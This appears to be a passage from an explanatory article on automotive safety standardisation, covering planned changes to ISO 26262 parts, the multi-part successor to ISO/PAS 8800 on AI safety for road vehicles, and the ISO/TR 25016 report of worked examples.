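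Part 3 is due to be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to DIN's *Road vehicles* project page. It is unclear from the title whether the new text will still mention preliminary architectural assumptions, and the published scopes for Parts 4, 8 and 10 mention no change to them. ISO's draft of Part 4 still includes the system architectural design. All three scopes still exclude nominal performance, so a detector that works as built but misses a pedestrian will remain largely a matter for ISO 21448 and the AI standards.

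ISO/PAS 8800 is to have a successor in several parts. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements and the AI safety life cycle. Part 2, numbered ISO 8800-2, is meant to apply to any AI technology, and later parts are meant to add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. ISO abandoned an earlier proposal with a similar number, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, in March 2026.

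More worked examples are also planned in ISO/TR 25016, a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. The project began on 2 June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, but BSI still lists it and both parts of ISO 8800 at the proposal stage. An example that followed a shortfall from a failed test to a revised vehicle architecture would be especially useful, because neither the stop-sign nor the battery example goes that far.
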